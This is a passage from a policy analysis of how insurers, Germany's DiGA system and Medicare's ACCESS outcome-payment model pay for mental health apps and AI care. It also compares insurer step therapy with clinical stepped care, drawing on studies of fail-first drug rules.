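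Corey McCann, Pear's chief executive, blamed insurers for refusing to pay for treatments that he said worked and saved money. Insurers had some reason to doubt this. In 2020 the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an independent group that assesses the value of new treatments, judged the evidence for Pear's opioid programme promising but inconclusive. reSET's list price was $1,665, about the same as 16 therapy sessions at $100 each. Regulators assess whether a device is reasonably safe and effective for its stated use, but an insurer also has to decide whether it is worth more than the other things the money could buy.

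Pear's position was worse because reSET, the first digital therapeutic the FDA authorised, was labelled for use together with outpatient treatment. An insurer that followed the label would pay for the counselling and another $1,665 for the software. But the trial behind the authorisation, which provided good evidence for reSET, had used it to replace some of the counselling. Aimee Campbell and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 507 people in addiction treatment to standard care or to standard care with the software in place of about two hours of counselling a week. People who got the software were more likely to be abstinent.

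The software might not have paid for itself even if insurers could have cut the counselling. Two hours of counselling a week for 12 weeks would cost $2,400 at $100 an hour, but much addiction counselling takes place in groups and costs far less per patient. A rule that software must come on top of a clinician's care protects the patient's access to the clinician, but it also makes the software an extra expense. Companies that can't sell it on those terms seem to have a reason to promise savings on staff instead.

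### Commercial plans and Medicaid

Coverage of digital therapeutics remains patchy, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable current count of the commercial plans or Medicaid programmes that pay for them. Highmark, a Pittsburgh insurer, adopted a general policy of covering prescription products, but several of the largest insurers have classed many of them as experimental or unproven. A few state Medicaid programmes have covered individual products.

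A count of insurers that cover digital therapeutics would also be of limited use, because coverage doesn't guarantee payment. Some insurers and states covered Pear's software, yet the company went unpaid for most prescriptions. A plan may cover one product for one diagnosis and require prior authorisation each time. An employer that funds its own plan can often decide separately what to cover, so an insurer's policy doesn't determine coverage for every worker whose plan the insurer administers.

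Part of the difficulty is legal, because software doesn't fit the usual benefit categories. It isn't a drug, so a pharmacy benefit may not include it, and it isn't a clinician visit or medical equipment. CMS told Congress that digital therapeutics outside mental health would need a new category of Medicare benefit. Private insurers can create their own category at any time, but many tend to follow Medicare.

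Employers more often buy wellness apps, many of them under licences like the one in the earlier example. These apps need no prescription or treatment plan, so a payer can find it easier to offer members an untested app alone than a cleared one alongside a therapist. This result is rather perverse, although each of the rules that produce it makes some sense.

### Germany's national test

Germany has gone furthest in paying for health apps. A 2019 law requires the statutory sickness funds, which cover more than 70 million people, to pay for any app in a national directory of digital health applications (DiGA in German). The first apps entered the directory in October 2020, including velibra, which treats anxiety disorders. Mental health has since been the largest category.

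The federal institute that regulates drugs and medical devices can list an app in the directory permanently if its maker already has good evidence of a benefit. If the evidence is only preliminary, the institute can list the app provisionally for a year, and sometimes for a second, and the funds pay for it while the maker runs a proper trial. The benefit can be medical, such as less severe depression, or an improvement in care, such as easier access to treatment.

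Provisional listing gets a promising app to patients sooner and gives its maker some income while it gathers evidence, but the funds also pay for some apps that turn out not to work. By the end of 2024 the directory had admitted 68 apps, and only 12 had proved their benefit when they entered, according to the funds' national association. Several of the others left after failing to prove it. Still, Germany's deadline is a clear improvement on the nine years that Britain waited for an independent trial of computerised CBT.

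The standard of proof is less demanding than it may look, because a maker can compare its app with no treatment or with usual care if that reflects what patients currently get. A doctor can therefore infer from a listing in the directory that an app probably helps, but can learn very little from it about whether to prescribe the app instead of therapy.

### Prices and the funds' objections

A maker sets its own price for the first year, within some limits. After that it must negotiate with the funds' association, and an arbitration board decides if they can't agree. The average price of a course, which usually lasts 90 days, has started at more than €500 and fallen to roughly €225 after negotiation. A therapist in the statutory system gets a little over €100 per session, so a course at the negotiated price costs about as much as two sessions.

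By the end of 2024 patients had activated about 861,000 app prescriptions at a total cost of about €234 million, or an average of €272 each. The funds spend more than €300 billion a year on health care, so the apps are not a serious threat to their budgets. Their larger objection is that they have to pay high prices for apps before anyone knows whether they work, which they would not do for most other treatments. They want negotiated prices from the first day.

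Makers have also had trouble, even though Germany obliges insurers to pay for their apps, a guarantee Pear never had. The maker of zanadio, a popular obesity app, became insolvent when the arbitration board cut the app's price from about €500 to €218. The negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, and a maker may have to repay the difference if the negotiations run late.

A 2024 law requires that from 2026 at least 20% of an app's price depend on its performance. The measures include how much patients use the app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health. For an app priced at €225, at least €45 is at risk. This should make it harder for makers to collect the full price for apps that patients abandon. But paying for use could give makers a reason to keep patients on the app when they should move on to a therapist, and satisfaction is a poor guide to recovery. Health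 ratings will also be missing for many patients who drop out, as they are in app trials.

### Did the apps replace therapy in Germany?

No published study seems to show that German patients lost psychotherapy because of these apps, but that isn't strong evidence that none did. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar patients with and without an app and count how many in each group later started therapy. The trials that makers run for the directory mostly measure symptoms.

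The national totals are unlikely to show whether the apps have replaced therapy, because too few people use the apps. If a third of the 861,000 activations were for mental health, that would be nearly 70,000 a year over a little more than four years. Well over a million Germans have outpatient psychotherapy each year. If the apps had replaced therapy for one user in ten, about 7,000 patients a year would have gone without it, and changes in the number of therapists or in demand for therapy could easily hide a drop of that size.

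The system's design is somewhat reassuring because patients don't have to try an app before they can get therapy. A doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe an app, and a member can also get one directly from a sickness fund by showing a diagnosis. German patients often wait months for psychotherapy, so many of them probably use an app while they wait or because they aren't seeking therapy at all. Some presumably feel well enough afterwards to give up their place on the waiting list. This counts as a success if they stay well, and the funds' claims records could show how many later return for treatment.

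The direct route deserves watching because a fund that pays €225 for an app could save more than €775 if the member then decided against a course of therapy costing over €1,000. The fund can't legally refuse the therapy, but it can advertise the app instead.

### The American roadmap for clinical AI

American policy may be moving towards paying for AI more directly. In November 2026 CMS published an eight-page roadmap for "safe and reliable" AI in health care. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, describes it as the most concrete step so far towards making AI a form of care that insurance covers, rather than only a tool for doctors. He thinks AI could become patients' first point of contact in some settings, the part of care that Kaiser's clinicians were striking over.

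The roadmap proposes paying for results in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. It also outlines possible partnerships with states to test new payment methods in Medicaid. CMS told Bettelheim that it meant the document to guide future payment, so the roadmap does not authorize companies to bill. It also does not require anyone to use AI.

CMS proposes to start with lower-risk uses of AI that acts without a clinician, and to allow more autonomy if the evidence supports it. This order is sensible, but how well it works depends on which uses count as lower-risk. A chatbot that reminds people to walk more clearly does. One that teaches CBT skills is harder to classify, because it might look like coaching but a user could mention suicide.

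CMS also wants AI to meet a "better than today" standard. Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* reports that a federal official had used the phrase in September, when she argued for collecting only the data needed to show that the technology works and isn't causing harm. The light reporting would help small companies. But the standard depends on what "today" means for each patient, because the same chatbot could be better than no care and worse than a good therapist. CMS writes that the risks of AI should be weighed against delayed access and inconsistent care, which is reasonable as long as it doesn't assume every patient is still waiting for care.

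Existing fees create a separate incentive. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) argues that paying for each visit or procedure holds back useful AI and raises costs where providers do adopt it. Bettelheim similarly argues that Medicare could keep paying rates based on doctors' labour for services that now need much less of it. If AI could do most of the work behind a $100 session and the fee stayed at $100, the clinic would gain and the payer would save nothing. The payer would then want to cut the fee, and a clinic that still relied on people would struggle to cover its costs. *When AI Becomes Part of Medicine*, the law firm Epstein Becker Green's commentary on CMS's request for advice about AI in primary care, asks what will happen to the "human in the loop" once automation is more financially attractive than keeping the staff.

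Bettelheim doesn't list mental health among the uses. It could still be included through ACCESS, Medicare's test of paying technology companies and clinics for patients' outcomes. ACCESS already includes depression and anxiety, and the administration wants to expand it to primary care.

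## Medicare's test of paying for outcomes

CMS started testing ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) on 5 July 2026 and plans to run the test for ten years. Clinics get a fixed sum per patient but can lose up to half of it if too few patients get better. Without that condition, a fixed sum gives a clinic a reason to use software whether or not the software works. Patients and organisations join voluntarily. Only patients in Original Medicare can take part, not members of the private Medicare Advantage plans. One of the four tracks covers depression and anxiety, and the others cover chronic pain and two groups of heart, kidney and metabolic conditions.

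### What $180 buys

For depression or anxiety, an organisation can receive up to $180 for a patient's first year and $90 for a follow-on year, according to CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which sets the rates until the end of 2027. Medicare pays 80% of the first-year sum ($144), and the patient owes the other $36. CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026) gives the payment schedule for the chronic pain track, which has the same first-year rate. Medicare pays $12 a month for six months and holds back the remaining $72 until it has the year's results.

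Medicare's 2026 rate for an hour with a psychologist is $167, so $180 would buy about 65 minutes over a year, or a little over five minutes a month. The $180 also has to cover the software, a supervising doctor and any staff who answer patients. PHTI had estimated that Medicare could save money on devices for depression and anxiety priced at up to $270, but ACCESS pays a third less than that for the device and all the care around it.

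CMS seems to have set the price low on purpose. *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that officials at a September event presented payment rates that "require efficient use of technology". CMS's *Request for Applications* also links the design to AI, noting that sellers of AI services are starting to charge for results, which is less risky for them because each extra customer costs little.

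An organisation that joins ACCESS can't bill Medicare's ordinary fees for the patients it enrols. A psychology practice could receive $1,670 for ten hours of ordinary therapy or $180 for a year of ACCESS, so it probably won't enrol anyone it plans to see every week. A company that relies mostly on software gives up much less in fees when it enrols a patient.

A patient without supplementary insurance pays $334 for ten hours of therapy, which is her 20% share. ACCESS costs her at most $36, and the organisation may waive that charge if it does so for everyone.

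### What counts as improvement

To qualify for the first-year payment, a patient needs a starting score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 or both. A PHQ-9 score that starts at 10 or more must fall by at least five points, and a GAD-7 score that starts at 10 or more must fall by at least four. A score that starts below 10 on either questionnaire must still be below 10 at the end.

Suppose the 70-year-old woman with depression enters the program with the same scores as the office worker, 13 for depression and 9 for anxiety, and finishes the year with 7 and 8. She counts as a success, although she has neither halved her depression score nor reached remission. If her anxiety score had risen to 10, she would count as a failure, because CMS gives no credit for meeting only one target. She also has to answer one question about whether she feels better or worse than at the start, but her answer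 doesn't affect the payment.

Requiring a fixed five-point drop produces some odd results. A patient who goes from 24 to 19 counts as a success despite still having moderately severe depression, while one who goes from 13 to 9 counts as a failure despite now scoring below the usual cut-off. If the first patient stays for a second year, her score has to fall another five points, to 14. But the rule gives organisations little reason to avoid very ill patients, because their scores have more room to fall.

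### How the cuts work

An organisation gets full payment if at least half of its patients meet all their targets. Below that, Medicare cuts the payment in proportion:

outcome cut = 1 − (share of patients who meet every target ÷ 50%)

A second cut applies if more than 10% of patients start certain kinds of care for the same condition with another Medicare provider:

outside-care cut = 1 − (share of patients with no listed care elsewhere ÷ 90%)

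CMS caps the first cut at 50% and the second at 25%, and applies only the larger of the two. For 100 patients who stay the full year, the results look like this:

| Met every target | No listed care elsewhere | Outcome cut | Outside-care cut | Medicare pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 95% | None | None | $14,400 |
| 55% | 85% | None | 5.6% | $13,600 |
| 40% | 85% | 20% | 5.6% | $11,520 |
| 20% | 85% | 50% (capped) | 5.6% | $7,200 |

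Between the threshold and the cap, one more patient who misses a target reduces the organisation's payment by $288, twice what Medicare would pay for her whole year. (One patient in 100 is a fiftieth of the 50% threshold, and a fiftieth of $14,400 is $288.) By the same arithmetic, one more patient who starts listed care elsewhere reduces the payment by $160, but only if the outside-care cut is the larger one. In the third row, for example, the payment would still be $11,520 if ten more patients saw a psychiatrist.

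So an organisation whose patients are doing badly has no financial reason to keep them from seeing other clinicians. It even has a reason to refer them, since a patient who recovers is worth $288 to it whoever treated her. The penalty discourages referrals mainly at organisations that already meet their outcome threshold. That is much better than discouraging them mainly at organisations that don't, although even a successful organisation will have some patients who need another clinician.

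The 50% cap is harder to defend because it lets an organisation keep $72 per patient, the amount it has already received, even if nobody improves. A company with 10,000 such patients would keep $720,000. CMS can terminate the company's agreement for poor results, but the company could still have made money if its software was cheap enough.

### The changed list of substitutes

The first list of outside care, in the *Request for Applications*, included individual psychotherapy, Medicare's digital device codes and the set-up of remote monitoring. The revised list replaces psychotherapy with psychiatric diagnostic evaluation and the start of collaborative care.

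Medicare uses the same psychotherapy codes for a first session and a fortieth. So although CMS said it was targeting new care, under the first list a woman who had been seeing a therapist for two years and joined ACCESS for help between sessions might have counted against the organisation. Her sessions don't count under the new list. But a new therapist usually bills an evaluation before starting treatment, and that evaluation does count, so a patient who begins therapy elsewhere will often still count against the organisation.

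Medicare pays the outside clinician as usual in either case, and the patient loses nothing directly. Pressure on her would come from the organisation, which can request her Medicare claims and see where else she has received care. The organisation must refer her to a suitable clinician if she needs more than it offers, but neither list exempts an evaluation it recommended. CMS accepts that some outside care is appropriate, and the 10% allowance is meant to leave room for it.

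### How many patients would have improved anyway

Many depressed people get better without any new treatment. They also tend to sign up for help when they feel worst, so their symptom scores would probably fall afterwards even if the software did nothing. The payment formula does not deduct for this improvement.

The Therabot trial gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. This estimate assumes that individual changes in PHQ-9 scores over the trial's four weeks form a bell curve around its averages, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The middle row adds the 1.4 points that an average app might achieve.

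| | Average fall | Share who fall by 5 points or more | Medicare's payment per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 2.6 points | 32% | $92 |
| Average app | 4.0 points | 42% | $121 |
| Therabot | 6.1 points | 59% | $144 |

On these assumptions, software with no effect would earn $92 of the possible $144, and an average app would earn only $29 more. (The sums ignore dropouts and the anxiety target, both of which would lower the success rates.)

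A year also gives patients much longer to recover than four weeks. In the British REEACT trial, where the average starting score was nearly 17, 60% of patients with usual GP care were below the cut-off for depression after 12 months. Most of those patients' scores must have fallen by well over five points. Some had antidepressants or counselling, but so will many people in ACCESS, because they can still get other care through Medicare. An organisation could plausibly reach 50% among the patients who answer its questionnaires even if it contributed little to their recovery.

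### Missing patients and early success

Medicare counts patients who leave or stop responding as failures, a stricter rule than many app trials use. On average, 28% of participants drop out of app trials. If Therabot lost that share of its users, its success rate would fall from 59% to about 42%, and Medicare would cut the payment by 16%. CMS chose the 50% threshold partly to allow for such losses.

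This gives organisations a strong reason to stay in touch with patients, mostly to collect the last questionnaire. Below the threshold, a $20 phone call pays for itself if it raises the chance of recording a success by seven percentage points. An organisation might sensibly spend more on tracking patients down than on treating them, although the calls could also reveal that someone is getting worse.

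The rules on timing are looser. For depression and anxiety, an organisation may submit a patient's final scores as early as 180 days before the year ends, shortly after the sixth month. A patient whose final scores meet the target still counts as a success if she relapses later. CMS had originally wanted final results at the end of the year "to ensure outcomes are sustained", according to the *Request for Applications*. A fair argument for the change is that a patient who has recovered by month six may have little interest in answering questionnaires in month twelve. But depression often returns, so a payer that wants lasting recovery would want the later score.

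Medicare's test may also let organisations submit a score from a good week. Suppose a patient starts at 14, needs a score of 9 or lower, and later moves between 8 and 13. The organisation could ask her to repeat the questionnaire from the sixth month onwards and submit the first score that passes. The published rules don't seem to forbid this, although CMS looks for suspicious patterns, can audit the records and can take back payments. An organisation that keeps billing after an early success must also keep reporting scores.

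### How little contact is enough

With each monthly claim, the organisation certifies that it is still providing active care. CMS requires "clinically appropriate" contact but does not specify the type or amount. Periodic check-ins and questionnaires about every three months can be enough. An organisation could probably comply with an app, automated messages and a doctor who judged these sufficient.

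The $180 payment fits poorly with the evidence on CBT apps. Everyone who enters the first year because of depression has a score of at least 10, the range where guided programmes have good evidence behind them but apps alone do not. Even the guided programmes that saved the most clinician time would still have needed about $210 worth of clinician time. Cheaper guides could reduce that, but with $180 to cover everything, an organisation has to use very little human guidance or have an AI provide it.

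The *Request for Applications* allows services in which software "deliver[s] treatment directly" under a clinician's oversight, and gives the example of a group of clinicians overseeing an FDA-cleared CBT app. Software that would normally need FDA authorisation may also qualify without it, through an FDA pilot called TEMPO.

### Who can't enrol

The behavioural health track excludes people with suicidal or homicidal thoughts, a disorder with psychotic features, bipolar I disorder, a severe eating disorder, or moderate to severe dementia. It also excludes people who are pregnant or in hospice care, and frail patients over 80. These limits are sensible because few such people have taken part in trials.

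How well they work depends on the screening. An organisation can confirm a patient's depression through its own assessment, another clinician's referral, or a diagnosis in her records, and an old diagnosis is weak evidence of whether she is suicidal today. The PHQ-9 includes a question about self-harm, and CMS doesn't let organisations change the wording, so they can't leave that question out as Kaiser did. But an organisation has 60 days after enrolment to submit the first scores.

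When patients become ineligible during the year, CMS excludes them from the success rate. It isn't clear whether this includes someone who becomes suicidal in month five. If it does, some of the worst outcomes would be left out of both the payment calculation and the published figures, while a patient who lost interest would count as a failure.

### The case for the design

CMS would answer that ACCESS adds an option and takes nothing away. Patients keep all their Medicare benefits and can see any Medicare provider while enrolled. They can leave or switch organisations after 90 days. Their own doctor can bill about $30 for reviewing an update from the organisation, up to roughly $100 a year, so someone outside the company has a paid reason to notice if a patient isn't improving. (That $100 is not far below the $144 that Medicare pays for the treatment.)

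Each organisation must enrol in Medicare, use licensed clinicians and appoint a doctor as medical director. The director must approve a patient safety plan, monitor outcomes and check the reported scores. This is considerably more oversight than a wellness app gets, but the published rules don't appear to limit how many patients one director can cover. A director who worked 2,000 hours a year and covered 20,000 patients would have six minutes a year for each patient.

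CMS will also publish every organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were. This could work better than the payment formula, because patients and doctors could compare two companies that both passed the 50% threshold. They can't do so yet, because the first patients joined in July 2026 and organisations can't report even an early success until January 2027.

### What the randomised evaluation could show

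The evaluation may prove more useful than the payment method. When a patient tries to join, a computer checks her eligibility and randomly assigns her to a group. In the first year, nine in ten can enrol and one in ten goes into a control group for 12 months. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, people in the control group keep full access to ordinary Medicare services.

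Germany never ran a study like this. Medicare's claims record each therapy session, so researchers could count how many people in each group start or stop therapy. If the ACCESS group has fewer sessions, the software has probably replaced some of them. Symptoms will be harder to compare, because the organisations collect questionnaires from their own patients but not from the controls. CMS also plans to use surveys, but that comparison will depend heavily on how many of the controls answer.

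If Medicare's total spending falls, the savings could come from patients giving up therapy or from their needing less medical care. Ten hours of therapy with a psychologist cost Medicare $1,336 after the patient's share. If 11 of every 100 ACCESS patients gave up that much therapy, Medicare would recover everything it paid under ACCESS for all 100. CMS hopes that treating depression will lower medical costs, and cites a study in which people with major depression had annual medical costs $2,742 higher than people without it. Treatment won't remove all of that difference, since physical illness can also cause depression. The evaluators should report spending on therapy separately to help distinguish the two sources of savings.

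The Secretary of Health and Human Services can expand the model or make it permanent if it saves money without harming quality, or improves quality without raising costs. If an evaluation missed a small decline in mental health, patients' loss of therapy might look like a success.

Rare harms will be difficult to detect. Researchers would need on the order of 100,000 people, split 90:10, to detect a doubling of the crisis rate from one to two per 1,000. Medicare is large enough to provide that sample over ten years, but CMS may reduce or end the randomisation after the first year.

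### Who has joined, and who objects to the price

By April, CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations, most of which had never served Medicare patients, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. CMS then extended the application deadline to 15 May. The extension seems to have brought in few more, since Payerchin reports a total of 160 across all four tracks in September. The participants include virtual specialty practices, makers of wearable devices and app developers.

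It is hard to tell how many of the organisations in CMS's directory rely mainly on AI for treatment. The directory lists the conditions each organisation treats and will eventually include its outcomes, but CMS has not announced plans to show how much of the care comes from a person. A patient choosing between two organisations might not learn which one would treat her with a chatbot.

Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS Innovation Center, gave the rather modest example of a woman in her 70s who had a routine technology-enabled mood and wellness check between appointments. She said she hadn't taken her blood pressure, then took it during the call, which set off an alert to her nurses, who restarted her medication. The software extended clinicians' reach, and it worked because nurses were there to respond. It is unclear from Payerchin's account whether a person or an AI was on the call.

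Some mental health providers think $180 is too little for this kind of care. The track for diabetes and kidney disease pays $420. Anh Kremer, an executive at Sagent Behavioral Health in Minnesota, liked the idea of ACCESS until she saw the rates. "The economics just don't work," she says in Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’*. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that through ACCESS and three other payment models, CMS is adding financial risk faster than many providers can build the data systems to manage it.

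After CMS published the rates, 160 organisations were willing to join, which is some evidence that the price can work, at least for software companies or in the better-paid tracks. It doesn't answer Kremer's objection, though. If clinics with therapists stay out and companies with apps join, the price will have determined what kind of care ACCESS offers before any outcomes are known.

### The expansion and its imitators

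CMS announced in September 2026 that it would add four tracks in spring 2027, for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*. The substance use track could give products like Pear's reSET another way into Medicare, but probably for far less than reSET's old list price. By late November, CMS was also promoting the model in letters to patients, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026).

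Private payers could eventually matter more than Medicare in paying for outcomes. According to Payerchin, Health and Human Services Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said in September that payers covering 165 million Americans had pledged to adopt similar payments. CMS is offering these payers contract templates, billing codes and software for calculating the cuts.

Insurers can copy the ACCESS price without its protections. In Original Medicare, a patient who dislikes her ACCESS app can book a therapist, and Medicare will pay its usual share. In a Medicare Advantage or employer plan, the same insurer could offer the app, choose which therapists are in the network and decide whether to require prior authorisation. It would not have to randomise anyone or publish its results. Medicaid plans have an even more direct route, because CMS suggests that states let them offer ACCESS-like programmes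 under a rule for "cost-effective substitutes" for services that Medicaid already covers, if the patient is willing.

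## Step therapy and stepped care

A private plan that copied the ACCESS payment could go further and refuse to pay for a therapist until the member had tried the software. This would be step therapy, or "fail-first", which US insurers apply mostly to drugs. The plan might well call it stepped care, a clinical method in which patients start with the least intensive treatment likely to help them and move up if their measured progress is poor. Both start with the cheaper treatment, so members may not be able to tell from a short summary of the plan's policy which one they are getting.

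| | Step therapy | Stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the first step? | The insurer, in advance | A clinician, with the patient |
| Do severe cases skip it? | Only if the insurer grants an exception | Yes, after an assessment |
| What counts as failure? | A poor response or bad side effects, documented for the insurer | Too little improvement on a questionnaire, or a patient who has stopped |
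| How soon does anyone measure progress? | Often when a doctor requests the next treatment | Every session, or every few weeks |
| Who can override the order? | The insurer | The clinician and the patient |

These are the typical forms, and real rules can fall in between. The California Health Benefits Review Program, which analyses insurance bills for the state's legislature, notes in its *Technical Brief* (2026) that insurers also use step therapy to enforce guidelines written by medical societies. But a guideline leaves room for the doctor's judgement. *Macular Degeneration Drug Prescribing Patterns After Step Therapy Introduction in Medicare Advantage* repeats a common criticism of step therapy, that insurers pick the first drug without knowing anything about the individual patient.

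### One patient under two "chatbot first" rules

Suppose the office worker, whose PHQ-9 score is 13, has found a therapist who can see her next week. Her plan refuses to pay until she has used a chatbot for six weeks, and sends her a link to it. She gives up after ten days because it keeps suggesting the same breathing exercise. In week seven her doctor asks the plan to cover therapy. The plan's reviewer sees ten days of use and decides she hasn't given the chatbot a proper trial. She can start again or appeal, but she does neither.

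In the other version, a clinician first phones her, asks about self-harm and earlier treatment, and suggests the same chatbot. The clinician also books a therapist appointment for week six in case she needs it. She again stops using the chatbot after ten days. In week three someone calls her, hears about the breathing exercise, sees that her score is still 13, and moves the appointment up to week four.

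Both plans offer a chatbot first and a therapist if it doesn't work. They differ mostly in how they treat a patient who stops using the chatbot. The first plan doesn't yet count the treatment as having failed, while the second takes stopping as a reason to move her to more intensive care. This difference matters more with software than with drugs. An insurer can see whether a patient collected her pills but not whether she took them, whereas a chatbot logs every minute of use, so a plan could require ten hours before accepting that the chatbot had failed.

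### What fail-first rules did to patients on drugs

There don't seem to be any studies of a rule that made patients try software before seeing a therapist. The evidence that fail-first rules do harm comes almost entirely from their use with psychiatric drugs.

The best-known case is Maine, where Medicaid stopped paying for some newer antipsychotics in July 2003 unless the patient had tried a preferred drug first or the doctor had obtained special approval. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues (2008) compared people with schizophrenia in Maine with similar people in New Hampshire, which had no such rule. The Maine patients were 29% more likely to stop or interrupt their medication, and the state saved little or nothing, according to Harvard Medical School, where Soumerai was a professor. Maine dropped the rule for antipsychotics within a year.

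The rule also covered drugs for bipolar disorder. *Association Between Prior Authorization for Medications and Health Service Use* (2011) compares 946 Maine patients who started treatment under the rule with 1,014 who had started a year earlier. Within eight months, about 40% of the first group had gone more than 30 days without any bipolar medication, compared with 32% of the second. Among the less ill patients who stopped, emergency visits rose by about one a month for every six patients. The more severely ill patients instead went to fewer mental health appointments after stopping. The researchers detected no effect on hospital stays, although eight months is a short time to look for one.

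Maine's rule was supposed to move patients from a cheap drug that didn't work to a better one. But an earlier study by the same group had found that more patients stopped their medication, while switching between drugs did not increase. Some patients apparently left treatment altogether instead of moving to the next step, which seems especially relevant to chatbots.

The office worker is more like the patients in *The Effects of Antidepressant Step Therapy Protocols on Pharmaceutical and Medical Utilization* (Mark, Gibson, McGuigan and colleagues, 2010). The paper compared about 61,000 antidepressant users across two employers that introduced step therapy and two that did not. The supply of antidepressants fell by 3.9% at first but caught up within about a year. Hospital admissions rose by 17% and emergency visits by 37%, relative to the other employers, and the extra medical spending cancelled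 out the savings on drugs.

Those increases are large enough to be a little suspicious. Admissions and emergency visits for mental health rose by 21% and 18%, but neither increase was statistically significant. It would be odd if a rule about antidepressants sent people to hospital mainly for reasons other than mental health, so something else may have changed at the two employers. *Limitations of Retrospective Research*, a letter criticising the study, also objects that it ignored the other psychiatric drugs that many depressed patients take.

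Seabury's analysis covered 24 state Medicaid programmes, so its results are harder to attribute to the peculiarities of two employers. Patients with major depression were 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hospitalised for it in states that restricted antidepressants, or about one more patient in 60. The restrictions did not reduce Medicaid's overall spending. A related study of schizophrenia, described by AJMC, found that total costs were 16% higher in states that restricted antipsychotics.

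### Studies that found savings or little harm

Michigan's Medicaid programme also restricted antidepressants, with much milder results. *Prior Authorization for Antidepressants in Medicaid* reports that the share of patients starting on a non-preferred drug fell from 53% to 20%. Newly treated patients had no more interruptions, hospital stays or emergency visits than before. However, slightly fewer people started treatment (9 fewer per 10,000), and patients already taking a non-preferred drug were temporarily almost three times as likely to switch.

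A health maintenance organisation described in Managed Care exempted anyone who had taken an antidepressant in the previous six months from step therapy. It also waived the copayment on the first generic prescription. Its spending on antidepressants fell by 11.7%, or 36 cents per member per month, which would be $432,000 a year for a plan with 100,000 members. That figure includes only drug costs, not the cost of any extra hospital stays.

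On balance, the studies suggest that restricting access to medication does harm, at least in serious illness. In *Review of Outcomes Associated With Restricted Access to Atypical Antipsychotics*, five of eight studies found that restrictions cut drug spending but came with more use of other care or more patients stopping treatment. Three studies found higher overall costs and one found modest savings.

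Drug companies paid for much of this research, however, and they have an interest in showing that restrictions on their products backfire. Eli Lilly, which makes olanzapine, one of the drugs Maine restricted, helped fund the Maine schizophrenia study and employed two of its authors. Pfizer funded the study of employers, and Bristol Myers Squibb the one on schizophrenia costs. *Open Access to Antipsychotics in State Medicaid Programs* (Patel, Baser and colleagues, 2025) compared Michigan, which no longer restricts psychiatric drugs, with five states that do. Several of the researchers worked for the drug maker Otsuka or a data company. Among matched patients, 8.8% in Michigan and 23.6% in Illinois were hospitalized for serious mental illness. A gap that wide probably has a lot to do with how the two states run psychiatric care, not only with their drug rules.

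CHBRP, which has no product to sell, reviewed this literature and found "some evidence" that step therapy reduces the use of the restricted drugs and increases hospital stays. It uses that term when there are only a few studies and they have serious limits. It found no studies of the effect on symptoms or other health outcomes. Two of its three studies on hospital stays followed patients whose insurers had refused to pay for cariprazine, a branded antipsychotic. In one of them, 68.4% of the refused patients with depression never got the drug, and refused patients had 89% more mental health admissions than approved ones. But step therapy was the reason for fewer than 5% of the refusals in each study, so the two studies are better evidence of what can follow a refusal of any kind than of the effects of step therapy.

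### California's attempt to ban it

CHBRP reviewed the evidence because of Assembly Bill 1970, which would have banned step therapy for drugs that treat serious mental illness or addiction. An insurer could still have required another drug first if the FDA-approved label called for it.

CHBRP's *Analysis of California Assembly Bill 1970* (2026) expected the effects to be small. About 300 people would move from generic to branded drugs, and premiums would rise by a total of $2.44 million a year, or more than $8,000 per person switched. CHBRP expected no effect on public health, partly because it found some evidence that the branded antipsychotics work less well than the generics patients have to try first. For depression, it found no difference in symptoms between a commonly restricted branded drug and standard generics. These findings are the best argument for step therapy, since patients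 lose little by starting with a cheaper drug that works just as well.

According to CalMatters' *AB 1970* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill 69 to 0 in May and the Senate's health committee approved it 9 to 0 in June. Around 50 organisations supported it, including the state's medical and psychological associations, while the insurers' associations opposed it. An amendment in June let insurers keep step therapy for some versions of a drug if they covered at least one equivalent without it. On 13 August the Senate Appropriations Committee, which considers costs, held the bill back, ending its chances for that session. According to the committee's analysis, the bill could have cost the state's general fund "high tens of thousands" of dollars a year.

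AB 1970 would not have stopped a chatbot-first rule anyway. California law defines step therapy as a sequence of prescription drugs, and CHBRP left psychotherapy out of its analysis. (Other state and federal laws may limit such a rule.)

### How much of this applies to therapy

Some of the harm in these studies is specific to drugs. A person with schizophrenia who stops an antipsychotic has a high risk of relapse, and stopping some psychiatric drugs suddenly causes withdrawal symptoms. Someone with moderate depression who hasn't started therapy has no treatment to stop. Most of the drug studies also concern people much more ill than the office worker. Applying a figure like Maine's 29% to a chatbot would be a mistake.

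The delay and dropout seem likely to carry over, because they come from the rule more than from the drug. A patient who asks for one treatment learns that she must try another first and then come back to ask again, and some people don't come back. In a survey that Mark and colleagues cite, nearly 17% of patients whose prescription ran into a step therapy rule ended up with no medication. Depression makes dropout more likely because it drains the energy people need for forms and phone calls.

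A chatbot has one advantage over a generic drug as a first step, in that a patient can start using it the same evening, whereas a patient whose pharmacy turns her away may go home with nothing. If the chatbot helps even slightly, the delay will do less harm than the same weeks without treatment.

But the main defence of step therapy for drugs does not carry over to chatbots. In Michigan and California, the cheap first step was about as good as the expensive one. No trial has shown that an unguided app or chatbot is about as good as individual therapy. A chatbot-first rule would therefore combine the administrative problems of drug step therapy with a first treatment that may well be worse, so I think the drug evidence is a fairly optimistic guide in at least this respect.

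### Trials of stepped care

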